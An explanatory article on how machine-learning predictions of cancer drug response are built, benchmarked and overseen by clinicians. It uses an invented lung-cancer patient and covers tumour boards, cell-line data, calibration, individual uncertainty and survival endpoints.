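# Human oversight of machine-learning drug-response predictions in cancer care

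## From tumour sample to treatment decision

A drug-response prediction is a model's estimate of how a tumour, or a patient, will respond to a particular drug. To build the model by machine learning, researchers collect data on many past tumours (which genes had mutated, how active each gene was, what the cells looked like under the microscope) and on how each tumour responded to the drug. A program then adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the recorded responses. A doctor can then enter a new patient's data and get an estimate. Oncologists want these estimates because tumours that look alike often respond very differently to the same drug, and a patient with advanced cancer may have time to try only one or two more drugs. Human oversight means having people examine an estimate, and accept or reject it, before it changes anyone's treatment.

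Maria, an invented patient, illustrates when an oncologist might use the estimate. She is 62 and has lung cancer that has spread to her liver. Chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy held the cancer back for ten months, but her latest scan shows it growing again. The usual next drug is docetaxel, an older chemotherapy that shrinks the tumour in only a minority of patients. Her oncologist wants to know whether another treatment would work better against her tumour.

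### The sample and the laboratory report

The oncologist orders a new biopsy because tumours change under treatment, and the tissue from Maria's first diagnosis may no longer represent the disease. Maria consents, and a radiologist guides a needle into one of the liver tumours and removes a few thin cores. The pathologist then takes responsibility for the sample, confirms that the tissue is lung cancer and checks that it holds enough tumour cells to test. A laboratory sequences the DNA by reading the order of its chemical letters, usually in a panel of cancer genes. Bioinformaticians then run software that finds where the sequence differs from normal. Some centres also measure gene activity, or scan the stained slides for analysis by image software.

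The oncologist receives a laboratory report, and the molecular pathologist or clinical scientist who signs it is responsible for its accuracy. Doctors rely heavily on this report but have little time to read it. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Need Analysis of Clinician-Oriented Integrated Precision Oncology Decision Support Tools*, say such reports have become harder to read and search as knowledge of cancer genes has grown. They also observed 46 meetings at Peking University Cancer Hospital, where specialists from several departments discussed difficult cases for 10 to 20 minutes per patient.

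### Looking up a mutation, or learning a prediction

The simplest way to choose a drug from the report is to look up the mutation. In melanoma, a mutation called BRAF V600E keeps a growth signal switched on, and the drug vemurafenib blocks the faulty protein. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, recounts that laboratory and early clinical results gave researchers strong reason to expect the drug to fail without the mutation, so they ran the definitive trials only in patients who had it. A doctor can check every step of such a match by finding the mutation on the report and the drug's label, and by reading the trial.

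Software can also look up such links. *Precision oncology's translation gap* (Byrne and Kolesar, 2026) describes the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database of them with an algorithm to search it. In a prospective trial, the Almanac produced a median of two suggested therapies per patient, and 47% of the patients received a treatment strategy it had identified.

Suppose that Maria's tumour has no mutation with an approved drug for lung cancer. Suppose also that her hospital, ahead of most, runs a learned model, which takes in the activity of some 15,000 genes. In its plainest form such a model multiplies each measurement *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

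*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

The weights come from the training data, and newer models often use many layers of such sums. For Maria, the output is a 34% chance of response to a drug approved for a different cancer, compared with 12% for docetaxel.

No single gene explains the 34%, and no trial has tested any one of the weights. Any evidence concerns how often the whole model's estimates came true in patients who were not in the training data, which is the subject of the next section. If the model learned from patients unlike Maria, the 34% may mean very little for her. *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Mihaela Aldea, a medical oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, told colleagues at the 2026 World Conference on Lung Cancer to make sure that a patient resembles the population in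 which developers built the test.

### Predictive and prognostic markers

Another reason to treat the 34% with care is that some tumours do comparatively well on almost any treatment, and a model may have learned to recognise those. A predictive marker is a measurement that indicates who benefits from a treatment, while a prognostic marker indicates the likely course of the disease, whatever the treatment. A single marker can be both, and the FDA-NIH group warns that researchers generally cannot tell the two apart if they study only patients who received the drug.

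The table uses invented figures to illustrate the difficulty. Each row describes a different marker, in a trial that randomly assigned patients to a new drug or the standard one. The percentages are the share of patients still alive after two years.

| Type of marker | Marker present, new drug | Marker present, standard drug | Marker absent, new drug | Marker absent, standard drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
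| Prognostic only | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Prognostic and predictive | 60% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive, though both groups gain | 75% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Predictive, and only one group gains | 70% | 45% | 40% | 45% |

A marker is predictive when the difference in outcome between treatments changes with the marker. Someone who saw only the patients on the new drug would misjudge the markers in the top two rows. In the top row, the drug adds ten points to survival with or without the marker, so the marker doesn't help in choosing a treatment. But 70% of patients with the marker survive on the drug and 50% of those without it, which looks like a reason to give it to patients with the marker. In the second row, patients with the marker gain 25 points from the drug and the others gain nothing, but the marker looks useless because survival on the drug is 60% in both groups. Even a predictive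 marker may not settle the choice. In the third row, everyone should probably have the new drug, unless its side effects or cost outweigh the smaller of the two groups' gains.

TumorSight Risk, a breast-cancer tool from the company SimBioSys, is a recent example of a prognostic marker made with AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in October 2026. It applies to early-stage (I to IIIA) tumours that carry hormone receptors and lack high levels of the protein HER2, so it would not apply to a patient like Maria. According to ABC News' *New FDA-cleared AI tool could help predict if breast cancer will return* (2026), the software needs no extra scan because it analyses the tumour and surrounding tissue on the patient's existing MRI. It combines this analysis with pathology results and clinical information to produce a score from 0 to 100 and a low, intermediate or high risk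 category.

The retrospective validation study covered 2,138 patients, 183 of whom had a recurrence. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports results for two groups, low-risk and high-risk, which together include every patient. After five years, 95.5% of the low-risk group and 89.6% of the high-risk group were alive without recurrence. After ten years, the figures were 88.9% and 69.6%. The gap shrank somewhat when the investigators adjusted for clinical factors, but high-risk patients still had recurrences at about 2.2 times the rate of low-risk patients.

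That is useful information about the disease, but it doesn't compare treatments, so a woman with a score of 70 cannot learn from it whether chemotherapy would lower her risk. Patients and doctors can easily miss this distinction because the result can arrive before surgery, while they are discussing what to do. A high risk may well be a reason to consider more treatment, but other evidence is needed to choose the treatment and judge whether it will work. Researchers have run large trials of older breast-cancer tests based on gene activity. *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology, 2026) lists several, including OPTIMA, which used a 50-gene test to look for high-risk patients who could avoid chemotherapy.

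A test closer to Maria's situation uses stained slides to assess a protein called TROP2. Software measures the share of the protein in each tumour cell that is on the outer membrane, and counts a tumour as positive if this share is at or below 0.56 in at least 75% of the cells. In TROPION-Lung01, a phase III trial, patients with positive tumours did better on the drug datopotamab deruxtecan than on docetaxel. Because the trial had a docetaxel arm, researchers could examine whether the marker predicted benefit from the drug or only a patient's outlook regardless of treatment. Aldea considers it predictive of benefit, but adds that nobody has yet published a prospective validation.

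### The molecular tumour board

Maria's oncologist now has a laboratory report and a model output that do not clearly favour any treatment, and refers the case to the molecular tumour board, a group of oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and others who interpret a patient's molecular results and recommend treatment. *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* (Russo, Giacobini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of such boards. Most boards had ten members or fewer, and weekly meetings were the most common schedule among boards that reported one. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asks for at least a medical oncologist with genomic expertise, a pathologist with molecular training and a clinical geneticist, according to CancerNetwork's *ESMO Develops Molecular Tumor Boards Guidelines to Standardize Practice* (2025).

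The board goes through the mutations and asks what each does and whether a drug exists for it. The first selection can be broad. In the two Italian trials behind *Mapping Genomic Heterogeneity in Pediatric and Adolescent–Young Adult Sarcomas*, the board called a mutation "potentially actionable" if an approved or experimental drug could in theory target it, directly or through the same pathway. Boards therefore grade the matches by strength of evidence, most often on ESMO's ESCAT scale, which runs from matches that have improved outcomes in clinical trials down to those with only laboratory support. The Canadian board in *Molecular Tumor Board-Guided Targeted Treatments for Biliary Tract Cancers* first considers drugs approved for the patient's own cancer, then clinical trials, and only then off-label use, meaning an approved drug outside its approved purpose. Maria's 34% concerns an off-label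 drug. The result goes into a written report. Under the ESMO recommendations by Westphalen, Boscolo Bielo and colleagues (2025), this report should also cover any further testing and any inherited mutation revealed by the tumour sample.

When Russo and colleagues pooled the randomised trials, treatment on a board's advice lowered the rate of progression or death by 27%. The gain in months is less impressive. Median time to progression was 2.3 months against 2.0 in one trial, and 5.5 against 2.9 in the most favourable. The estimated death rate was 13% lower, but the margin of error just includes no effect. Byrne and Kolesar add that the meeting's contribution is hard to separate from that of the drugs it recommends. Many patients also receive no new treatment. ESMO's benchmarks for the share of patients who should receive a therapy on the board's advice are 10% (minimum), 25% (recommended)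 and 33% (optimum).

### The conversation and the prescription

The board advises the treating oncologist, who decides with the patient. *Implementation of a molecular tumour board in LATAM* describes how, at the Instituto Alexander Fleming in Buenos Aires, the treating oncologist brings the case to the board, receives its recommendation, discusses it with the patient and family, and makes the final choice of therapy. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* reports that the board in Augsburg, Germany, also leaves that choice to the treating physician. A board's advice can have more influence where funding is concerned. In France, Russo and colleagues note, access to an off-label targeted drug often requires a board's recommendation.

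Suppose Maria's board has suggested a clinical trial, with docetaxel as the fallback, and has set aside the drug the model ranked highest because it lacks evidence in lung cancer. Her oncologist has to explain all this, including how uncertain the estimates are, and find out what Maria wants from the months ahead. She may prefer a treatment with fewer hospital visits, or no treatment. Maria decides whether to consent. If she does, the oncologist signs the prescription and is responsible for it, whatever the model predicted.

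### Three arrangements of oversight

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or options to use in making a decision. US law has its own definition of the term, which a later section explains. In oncology, clinical decision support includes databases of mutations and trials, software that recommends therapies, literature search tools and predictive models. Zheng and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in Beijing, ten of whom had used at least one interactive tool of this kind. The specialists still wanted other tools, including models that predict treatment response.

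Such software can work under three arrangements of oversight, which differ in what happens if the human does nothing. Where a human approves each decision ("human in the loop"), Maria does not receive the drug the model proposes if the oncologist ignores the proposal. Where a human monitors and can intervene ("human on the loop"), the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. For example, software might adjust a dose by a fixed protocol while a nurse watches the log. Where the system acts alone, nobody is placed to stop it, and people discover a mistake only afterwards, if at all.

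Today's tools for choosing cancer drugs advise clinicians, who make the treatment decision. ASCO AI in Oncology reported in October 2026 that no AI tool has approval to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated, and that three conference speakers, from medical oncology, radiation oncology and surgery, all placed responsibility with the clinician. *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (Nittas, Ormond and colleagues, 2025) found much the same attitude in 2022 interviews with 17 experts, who often described machine learning as assistive rather than prescriptive and said that clinical use was still rare. Most were academics, and only one worked in a clinical setting.

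*AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports the views of US community-oncology and software executives. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology said she would never let an AI agent place orders and feels responsible for any order that carries her name. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence, which sells an AI reference tool for doctors, suggested some autonomy for daily patient check-ins and protocol-driven dose changes. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network objected that the clinician is still liable if an agent sorting patients' symptom reports fails to pass on a serious one. Indurlal would accept autonomy for low-stakes office work, such as creating a chart from a fax, where staff can correct an error later.

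The line between office work and treatment is not always clear. Even if an oncologist approves every prescription, a program that ranks forty drugs and displays only five has excluded the other thirty-five without anyone's approval. An agent that tidies up a patient's records may also rule out a drug before any doctor has looked at the case, if it cannot find a marker in the chart and enters it as negative. Indurlal wants such agents to flag the gap and request the missing result.

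## How models predict drug response and how reliable they are

Researchers train most drug-response models on cell lines, which are cancer cells that originally came from a patient and keep dividing in laboratory dishes. A laboratory can grow as many copies of a line as it needs and test a different drug on each. Ideally, Maria's model would learn from thousands of patients with tumours like hers who had each tried every available drug. Nobody can collect such data, because a patient receives only a few drugs and the tumour changes after each one.

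### Cell lines and dose-response curves

Much of the training data comes from two public collections, the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC) and the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE). According to *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction* (Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues, 2026), the CCLE has molecular profiles of about 1,000 cell lines but drug responses for only 479 of them and only 24 drugs, while the first of the two GDSC datasets has 333,292 responses from 970 lines and 403 drugs. Many developers combine the CCLE's profiles with GDSC's responses.

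To produce one response, a laboratory exposes a cell line to a drug at several concentrations and measures how many cells survive each. GDSC uses nine concentrations, each double the one before, and a fluorescent signal indicates how many cells are alive, as Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) describe in *The specification game*. Researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to the measurements. One common form has three adjustable numbers:

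*v*(*c*) = *e* + (1 − *e*) / (1 + (*c*/*k*)^*h*)

Here *v* is the share of cells alive at concentration *c*, compared with untreated cells. The number *e* is the share that survives however high the dose, *k* is the concentration at which the curve has fallen halfway to *e*, and *h* sets how steeply it falls.

Researchers reduce each curve to one number for the model, usually the IC50 or the area under the curve. The IC50 is the concentration that leaves half the cells alive, so a low IC50 means a sensitive cell line. The area under the curve is the curve's average height over a range of doses, with every tenfold increase in dose counting equally. An area of 1 means the drug did nothing, and an area near 0 means even the lowest dose killed almost every cell. *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* (Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, 2025) uses a range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴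 moles per litre, which is six tenfold steps. If a drug does almost nothing to a cell line up to 10⁻⁶ and kills nearly all the cells beyond that, the curve stays high for four of the six steps and the area is about 0.67. If another cell line already dies at 10⁻⁸, its area is about 0.33.

Most developers predict the IC50, but this value often lies above the highest dose tested. Codicè and colleagues found that this is true of 62% of the IC50 values in GDSC, which are therefore estimated by extending the fitted curve to doses without any data. The same problem affects 55% of cases in the CCLE, where the database enters the highest tested dose instead. The area under the dose-response curve can be calculated without going beyond the tested doses, but two laboratories with identical results at the doses they share will still report different areas if one tested a wider range. Sada Del Real and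 colleagues recommend using the same range for every drug.

### From features to a predicted value

A model that covers many drugs receives two lists of numbers, one describing the cell line and one describing the drug. In the data that Partin and colleagues assembled, the first list can include mutations, the number of copies of each gene, methylation (chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active), and the activity of 30,805 genes. The second list can be 1,613 calculated chemical properties or a "fingerprint" of 512 zeros and ones that records the small groups of atoms in the molecule. A model for a single drug needs only the cell-line list.

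In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) scrambled one kind of input at a time and retrained two models from scratch. Scores fell considerably only when the team scrambled gene activity or the drug's structure. Mutations, copy numbers and methylation added almost nothing to what gene activity already provided. This is inconvenient because hospitals can use DNA results more easily than measurements of gene activity.

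Before training, researchers divide the responses into sets. Partin and colleagues put 80% into a training set, 10% into a validation set and 10% into a test set. Suppose the true area for one drug and one cell line is 0.40 and the untrained model outputs 0.70. The training program shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over all the training data many times. With too much training, the model starts to fit quirks of the training data, so the program stops once the error on the validation set no longer falls. Researchers then score the model on the test set.

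The output is a predicted IC50 or area for one drug and one cell line, not a patient's probability of response like Maria's 34%. Some developers turn it into a yes or no with cut-offs, for example by calling the most sensitive quarter of values "sensitive" and the least sensitive quarter "resistant". Doctors instead judge response by comparing scans and classifying the change in the tumour as a complete response, a partial response, stable disease or progression. To predict the probability of that kind of response, a developer needs outcomes from patients. Bernett and colleagues also warn that even an accurate prediction of cell survival would not be a treatment recommendation. Different drugs work at different doses, so their IC50 values are not comparable, and tests on cancer cells alone don't measure damage to healthy tissue.

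### Models trained on patients

Other developers train their models on patient data from the start, using hospital records or trial data that link each patient's tumour to how the patient responded to treatment. Pathology slides are useful for this because laboratories already prepare them for diagnosis. Typically, software cuts the scanned slide into thousands of small tiles, a neural network turns each tile into a list of numbers, and a further step combines the lists into one prediction for the patient. Training may require only the slides and the patients' outcomes, so no pathologist has to mark which cells matter. This saves a great deal of work but makes the result harder to check than that of the TROP2 test described earlier, which measures a named protein by a fixed rule.

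Patient data include the outcome that models are meant to predict, but each patient's record covers only the drugs that the patient received, and doctors do not choose drugs at random. If they give the harsher treatment to fitter patients, a model may overestimate that treatment's effect, because the results may be due more to the patients' general health.

*AI biomarkers show promise for predicting cancer immunotherapy response* (2026), a news report on a review of such markers, describes their performance as promising but variable across tumour types. UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026) covers tools that predict treatment and survival outcomes in patients with advanced lung cancer who receive immunotherapy. Maria's oncologist might have wanted such an estimate before her first treatment, but it could indicate her likely outcome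 (prognostic) without showing whether immunotherapy would improve it (predictive).

Two short summaries from Yesil Science, a company that sells AI services for health care, illustrate the difficulty of telling whether a model predicts drug response or only risk. *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a model that combined several kinds of data and ranked patients by risk better than other markers did, but failed its main test of matching patients to drugs. *AI Predicts Treatment Response in Breast Cancer Trials* (Yesil, 2026) reports more success with models that identify patients who can safely skip chemotherapy. These results are compatible, because a model that predicts only risk may still identify women whose risk is so low that chemotherapy would help them little.

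### Why the choice of test data matters

A model's score depends heavily on which data the researchers held back for testing. They can hold back random pairs of a drug and a cell line, so that the model has already trained on the same drug with other lines and on the same line with other drugs. This tests whether the model can fill gaps in a partly complete table of results. They can instead hold back entire cell lines, which is closer to Maria's case, because her tumour is new to the model but the drugs are not. A company designing a new drug would want to hold back entire drugs. Researchers can also test the model on a dataset from another laboratory.

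Drugs differ so much in strength that a model can score well by learning each drug's average effect. Suppose drug A has an IC50 of 1, 2 and 3 in three cell lines, and drug B has an IC50 of 11, 12 and 13 in the same lines. A program that always predicts 2 for drug A and 12 for drug B achieves a correlation of 0.99 with the measurements, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. But it cannot identify which line is most sensitive to either drug, and an oncologist wants that kind of information about a patient.

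Codicè and colleagues tested for this in GDSC, with 948 cell lines and 223 drugs. They compared their own model, which used gene activity, protein levels and the drug's structure, with baselines that used no biological features. For random pairs, the baseline used only the identities of the drug and the cell line. For unseen cell lines, it predicted each drug's average, and for unseen drugs, each cell line's average. The table lists their correlations between predicted and measured IC50, first over all pairs and then within each drug.

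| Data held back | Model, all pairs | Baseline, all pairs | Model, within each drug | Baseline, within each drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cell lines | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Drugs | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Maria's case corresponds to the middle row. The model's 0.87 is only slightly higher than the 0.85 achieved without any information about the tumour. Within each drug, the correlation is 0.33, so the predictions account for about a tenth of the variation between cell lines (0.33² ≈ 0.11). Two older models in the same test, tCNN and GraphDRP, had correlations of 0.14 and 0.15.

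For unseen drugs, an even simpler baseline beat every model that lacked access to the tested doses. It used the highest dose the laboratory had tested as the predicted IC50, and reached a correlation of 0.61 over all pairs. Laboratories choose doses based on what they already know about a drug, so the dose range indicates how strong the drug is.

Sada Del Real and colleagues found a similar pattern with 561 cell lines and 238 drugs from GDSC. Their best performer was SparseGO, a neural network that some of the team had developed earlier and whose structure follows known biological processes. On random pairs, its correlation within a drug averaged 0.56, and 71% of the drugs exceeded 0.5. On unseen cell lines the average fell to 0.34 and only 3% of the drugs exceeded 0.5. (These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the values.)

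SparseGO did best on trametinib and refametinib, at 0.58 each, and worst on bortezomib and MG-132, at about zero. Trametinib and refametinib block MEK, a protein in the same growth pathway as BRAF, and tumours differ in how much they depend on that pathway. Bortezomib and MG-132 block the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins and is needed by nearly all cells. A model can probably predict differences in response between tumours only where the drug's mechanism creates them.

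On unseen drugs, SparseGO's correlation within a drug rose again to 0.47, and 48% of the drugs exceeded 0.5. Sada Del Real and colleagues credit the biological knowledge built into the model. Another explanation may be that some cell lines are easier to kill, since the averages for each cell line, in the bottom row of the table, reach 0.50 without any information about the drug.

The same study included TxGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind that received only the name and a short description of each cell line. It performed nearly as well as SparseGO over all pairs, but on unseen cell lines it scored only 0.13 within a drug. The study used the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what larger models could do with full molecular data.

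### Benchmarks with the averages removed

Bernett and colleagues built DrEval, a set of standard tests, to separate real prediction from the memory of averages. They trained on a third collection, the Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal (CTRPv2), and scored models by the share of variation they explain:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the overall average)

An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the overall average, and a negative value means they are worse than that. On random pairs of drugs and cell lines, predicting each drug's average response gave an *R*² of 0.675. Adding each cell line's average raised it to 0.736, and about half of the models in the benchmark did not significantly beat this baseline.

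The team then subtracted the baseline from both the predictions and the measurements, and scored what was left. On unseen cell lines, a complex neural network called DIPK explained 11% of the remaining variation. A random forest, an older method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 19%, and no model did better. When the researchers held back every cell line from one tissue type, every model explained less than 8%. On unseen drugs, the models explained essentially none of the variation.

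CTRPv2's roughly 400,000 dose-response curves come from only 886 cell lines and 545 compounds. A model that has to work on a new tumour therefore has in effect only 886 examples to learn from, each described by tens of thousands of numbers. Bernett and colleagues doubt that better modelling alone can overcome this limit, and call for larger, standardised screens. They also acknowledge that a more thorough search for the best settings might have helped the deep-learning models. DrEval did not yet include transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

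### Testing on another laboratory's data

Partin and colleagues, in a US project called IMPROVE, ran the broadest of these tests across datasets. They trained six models, five of them deep-learning models and one based on decision trees, on each of five datasets separately, then tested every trained model on all five. They repeated this over ten random splits. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the average *R*² ranged from 0.63 for the weakest model to 0.78 for the best.

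Every model did substantially worse on datasets it wasn't trained on, and many scores were negative. The UNO model had one of the best results, scoring 0.631 when trained on CTRPv2 and tested on the CCLE. Models trained on the CCLE mostly scored around zero or below on other datasets, probably because the CCLE covers so few drugs. The HiDRA model did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but after training on the first GDSC dataset, it kept on average only about 9% of its score when tested on others.

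Even the score of 0.631 may be too high. The datasets share drugs and cell lines, and Partin and colleagues acknowledge that their random splits can inflate scores. A model that had memorised which drugs are strong would carry some of that information over to the next dataset. The benchmark did not include a baseline that predicts each drug's average response, so it cannot show how much of UNO's score came from such memorisation.

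Some of the loss in accuracy comes from differences between laboratories, which use different chemical tests to count living cells and grow the cells in different conditions. When Sada Del Real and colleagues compared measurements of the same drugs on the same cell lines, the rank correlation between GDSC and CTRPv2 was only about 0.6. A model trained on one laboratory's measurements is unlikely to predict the other's results much better than the measurements themselves do.

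### From cell lines to patients

A patient's tumour differs from a dish of cells in ways that affect how well a drug works. It contains blood vessels, immune cells and several competing populations of cancer cells, and the body breaks the drug down while carrying it to the tumour. Bernett and colleagues came closer to these conditions by testing their models on leukaemia cells from patients and on cells from breast tumours grown in mice. Scores fell even further than they had between cell-line datasets, although some models still beat the averages on the breast-tumour cells.

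An earlier study, *Assessment of modelling strategies for drug response prediction in cell lines* (2020), applied models trained on cell lines to human tumours growing in mice. The predictions correlated moderately with response to erlotinib, at about 0.5, but failed for gemcitabine and paclitaxel. Erlotinib blocks one specific growth signal, whereas the other two are chemotherapies that attack dividing cells in general, which fits the pattern of trametinib and bortezomib.

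In *Predicting cancer drug TARGETS* (2021), researchers trained models on GDSC, a dataset from cells grown in dishes, and tested them on samples from patients. For drugs that block male hormone signalling in advanced prostate cancer, the model's score was associated with the response of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to follow the disease (*p* = 0.0252). This is encouraging for a model trained on cells in dishes. The *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong association, but a doctor would also need to know how often the prediction is right, which the *p*-value doesn't measure.

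One compromise is to train a model first on the plentiful cell-line data and then on a smaller set of samples from patients, as in *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* (2022). The patient-derived data included leukaemia samples and organoids, which are miniature tumours grown from a patient's cells. The extra training improved the predictions, but the models still predicted how samples respond in a laboratory.

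The most convincing evidence would come from a prospective trial, in which researchers fix the model in advance, enrol new patients and see whether its predictions are correct or its advice improves their outcomes. The trial of the Molecular Oncology Almanac was prospective, but the Almanac looks up known links between mutations and drugs rather than using a learned model. Researchers at Duke University did use learned predictors to choose chemotherapy in trials (described in a later section). Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology drug development and management*, still listed prospective evaluation at several sites as a future priority. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, observe that many AI systems in the wider field do well on past data but few reach lasting clinical use.

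### Discrimination and calibration

Two separate properties matter when a model estimates each patient's probability of response. The first is discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to patients who will respond than to those who will not. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen responder has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-responder. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

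A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance of response do respond. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated without ranking them well. If a programming error halved every estimate, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but Maria's 34% would become 17%. A model that gave every patient the average response rate would be perfectly calibrated for the group but could not tell patients apart.

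Maria's oncologist needs both. Comparing 34% with 12% for docetaxel is meaningful only if both numbers are well calibrated for patients like her, and calibration often worsens when a model moves to a hospital with different patients. Correlations from cell lines don't show whether a model is well calibrated, because predictions can correlate perfectly with the measurements and still be far too high.

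### How uncertain one patient's estimate can be

Discrimination and calibration are measured over a group. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much good discrimination and calibration guarantee for one person. Its example is a diagnostic model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from six predictors, including age, tumour size and a protein in the blood.

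The team began with a standard statistical model and varied the choices that another competent researcher might have made differently. They used 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining the measurements or handling missing ones, and training data from 3 hospitals (in Leuven, Rome and Malmö), for a total of 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples of patients, then used the resulting 59,400 models to estimate risk for the same 100 real patients, whose data were not used in training. To study large samples, the team generated artificial patients with the same statistical properties as the real ones.

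The models performed very well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. The researchers measured the spread of each patient's estimates, leaving out the most extreme 5%. When they changed only the random sample, the spread averaged 0.22 with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When they varied the other choices as well, it averaged 0.39 even with 10,000 training patients. A patient with that average spread could, for example, have received an estimate of 20% from one well-performing model and 59% from another. For one patient, the spread was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

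The spread also affected decisions. When the threshold for recommending surgery was a 10% risk, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient. More training data barely reduced this disagreement, because it came mainly from how researchers built the models and where they got their data. A hospital that buys one model never sees the disagreement. Developers can attach a range to an estimate or let the model abstain, as a later section explains, but the usual ranges reflect only the size of the training sample.

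Barreñada and colleagues argue that estimates from such models should inform the conversation between doctor and patient without dictating the outcome. A model can improve results over many patients even if its estimate for each one is uncertain. The uncertainty may well be larger for drug response, since few models in that field separate responders from non-responders as well as these models separate malignant from benign tumours.

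### A worked example with 100 patients

Suppose a model sorts patients into predicted responders and non-responders. Its sensitivity is the share of true responders it identifies, and its specificity is the share of true non-responders it identifies. If both are 70% and 20 of 100 patients would respond to the drug, the model identifies 14 of those 20 and misses 6. Of the 80 who would not respond, it correctly identifies 56 and wrongly labels 24 as responders.

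| | Would respond | Would not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted responder | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Predicted non-responder | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Someone who hears that the model is "70% accurate" may assume that a predicted responder has a 70% chance of responding. The true figure is 14 out of 38, or 37%. Most predicted responders do not respond, because non-responders are four times as common and even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. With a response rate *r*, the chance that a predicted responder responds is

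(sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

which here is 0.14 / 0.38. If half of all patients responded to the drug, the same model's positive predictions would be right 70% of the time. If only 10% responded, they would be right 21% of the time. A hospital therefore cannot take this figure from a study in which the response rate was different.

The model is still informative, because its prediction changes a patient's estimated chance of responding from 20% to either 37% or 10%. But a doctor who gave the drug only to the 38 predicted responders would withhold it from 6 patients it would have helped, and 24 of those treated would risk side effects without benefiting. How much these errors matter depends on the alternatives. If the other 62 patients have a drug that works in 15% of cases, most of them should probably take it. If they have no other option, some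 may reasonably want to try the first drug for a 10% chance of responding.

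## What a treatment decision needs beyond the prediction

Suppose the model correctly predicts that its top-ranked drug has a 34% chance of shrinking Maria's tumours. Her oncologist still cannot choose a treatment from that number alone. The prediction covers only whether the tumours would shrink on a scan, and Maria will also want to know whether the drug would help her live longer or feel better. The oncologist also has to consider the drug's side effects, which other treatments Maria would give up to take it, and whether the hospital can obtain it.

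### Tumour shrinkage, survival and quality of life

A tumour can shrink and then grow back within weeks. A drug that only stops a tumour from growing doesn't produce a response, though it may help the patient live months longer. Trials therefore also measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and overall survival, the time until death from any cause.

In *The Relationship Between Response Rate and Survival Benefits in Randomized Immunotherapy Studies*, Jain and Stebbing (2025) found that, across dozens of trials, a treatment's advantage in response rate accounted for about 50% of the variation in its effect on progression-free survival, but only 16% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. The second figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor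 antagonist treatment*, Germany's health technology institute considers a substitute for survival highly reliable only if the correlation is at least 0.85, even at the low end of its margin of error.

The same gap appeared in ROME, an Italian trial reported by Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues (2025) in *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*. They randomly assigned 400 patients, whose cancer had grown despite one or two earlier treatments, to standard treatment or to a therapy that a molecular tumour board had matched to the tumour. Tumours shrank in 17.5% of patients on matched therapy and 10% of those on standard treatment. After a year, 22% of the matched group and 8% of the standard group were alive without progression. But median overall survival was 9.1 months in the matched group and 7.9 in the standard group, a difference that chance could easily explain. More than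 half of the standard group switched to matched therapy once their cancer grew, which may have hidden a real survival benefit.

Longer survival doesn't guarantee better quality of life. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers 39 trials that had overall survival as a main outcome. The typical survival gain was 2.1 months. Quality of life improved in 12 trials and did not improve in 23, and the other four have no published data on it.

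### What else the oncologist has to weigh

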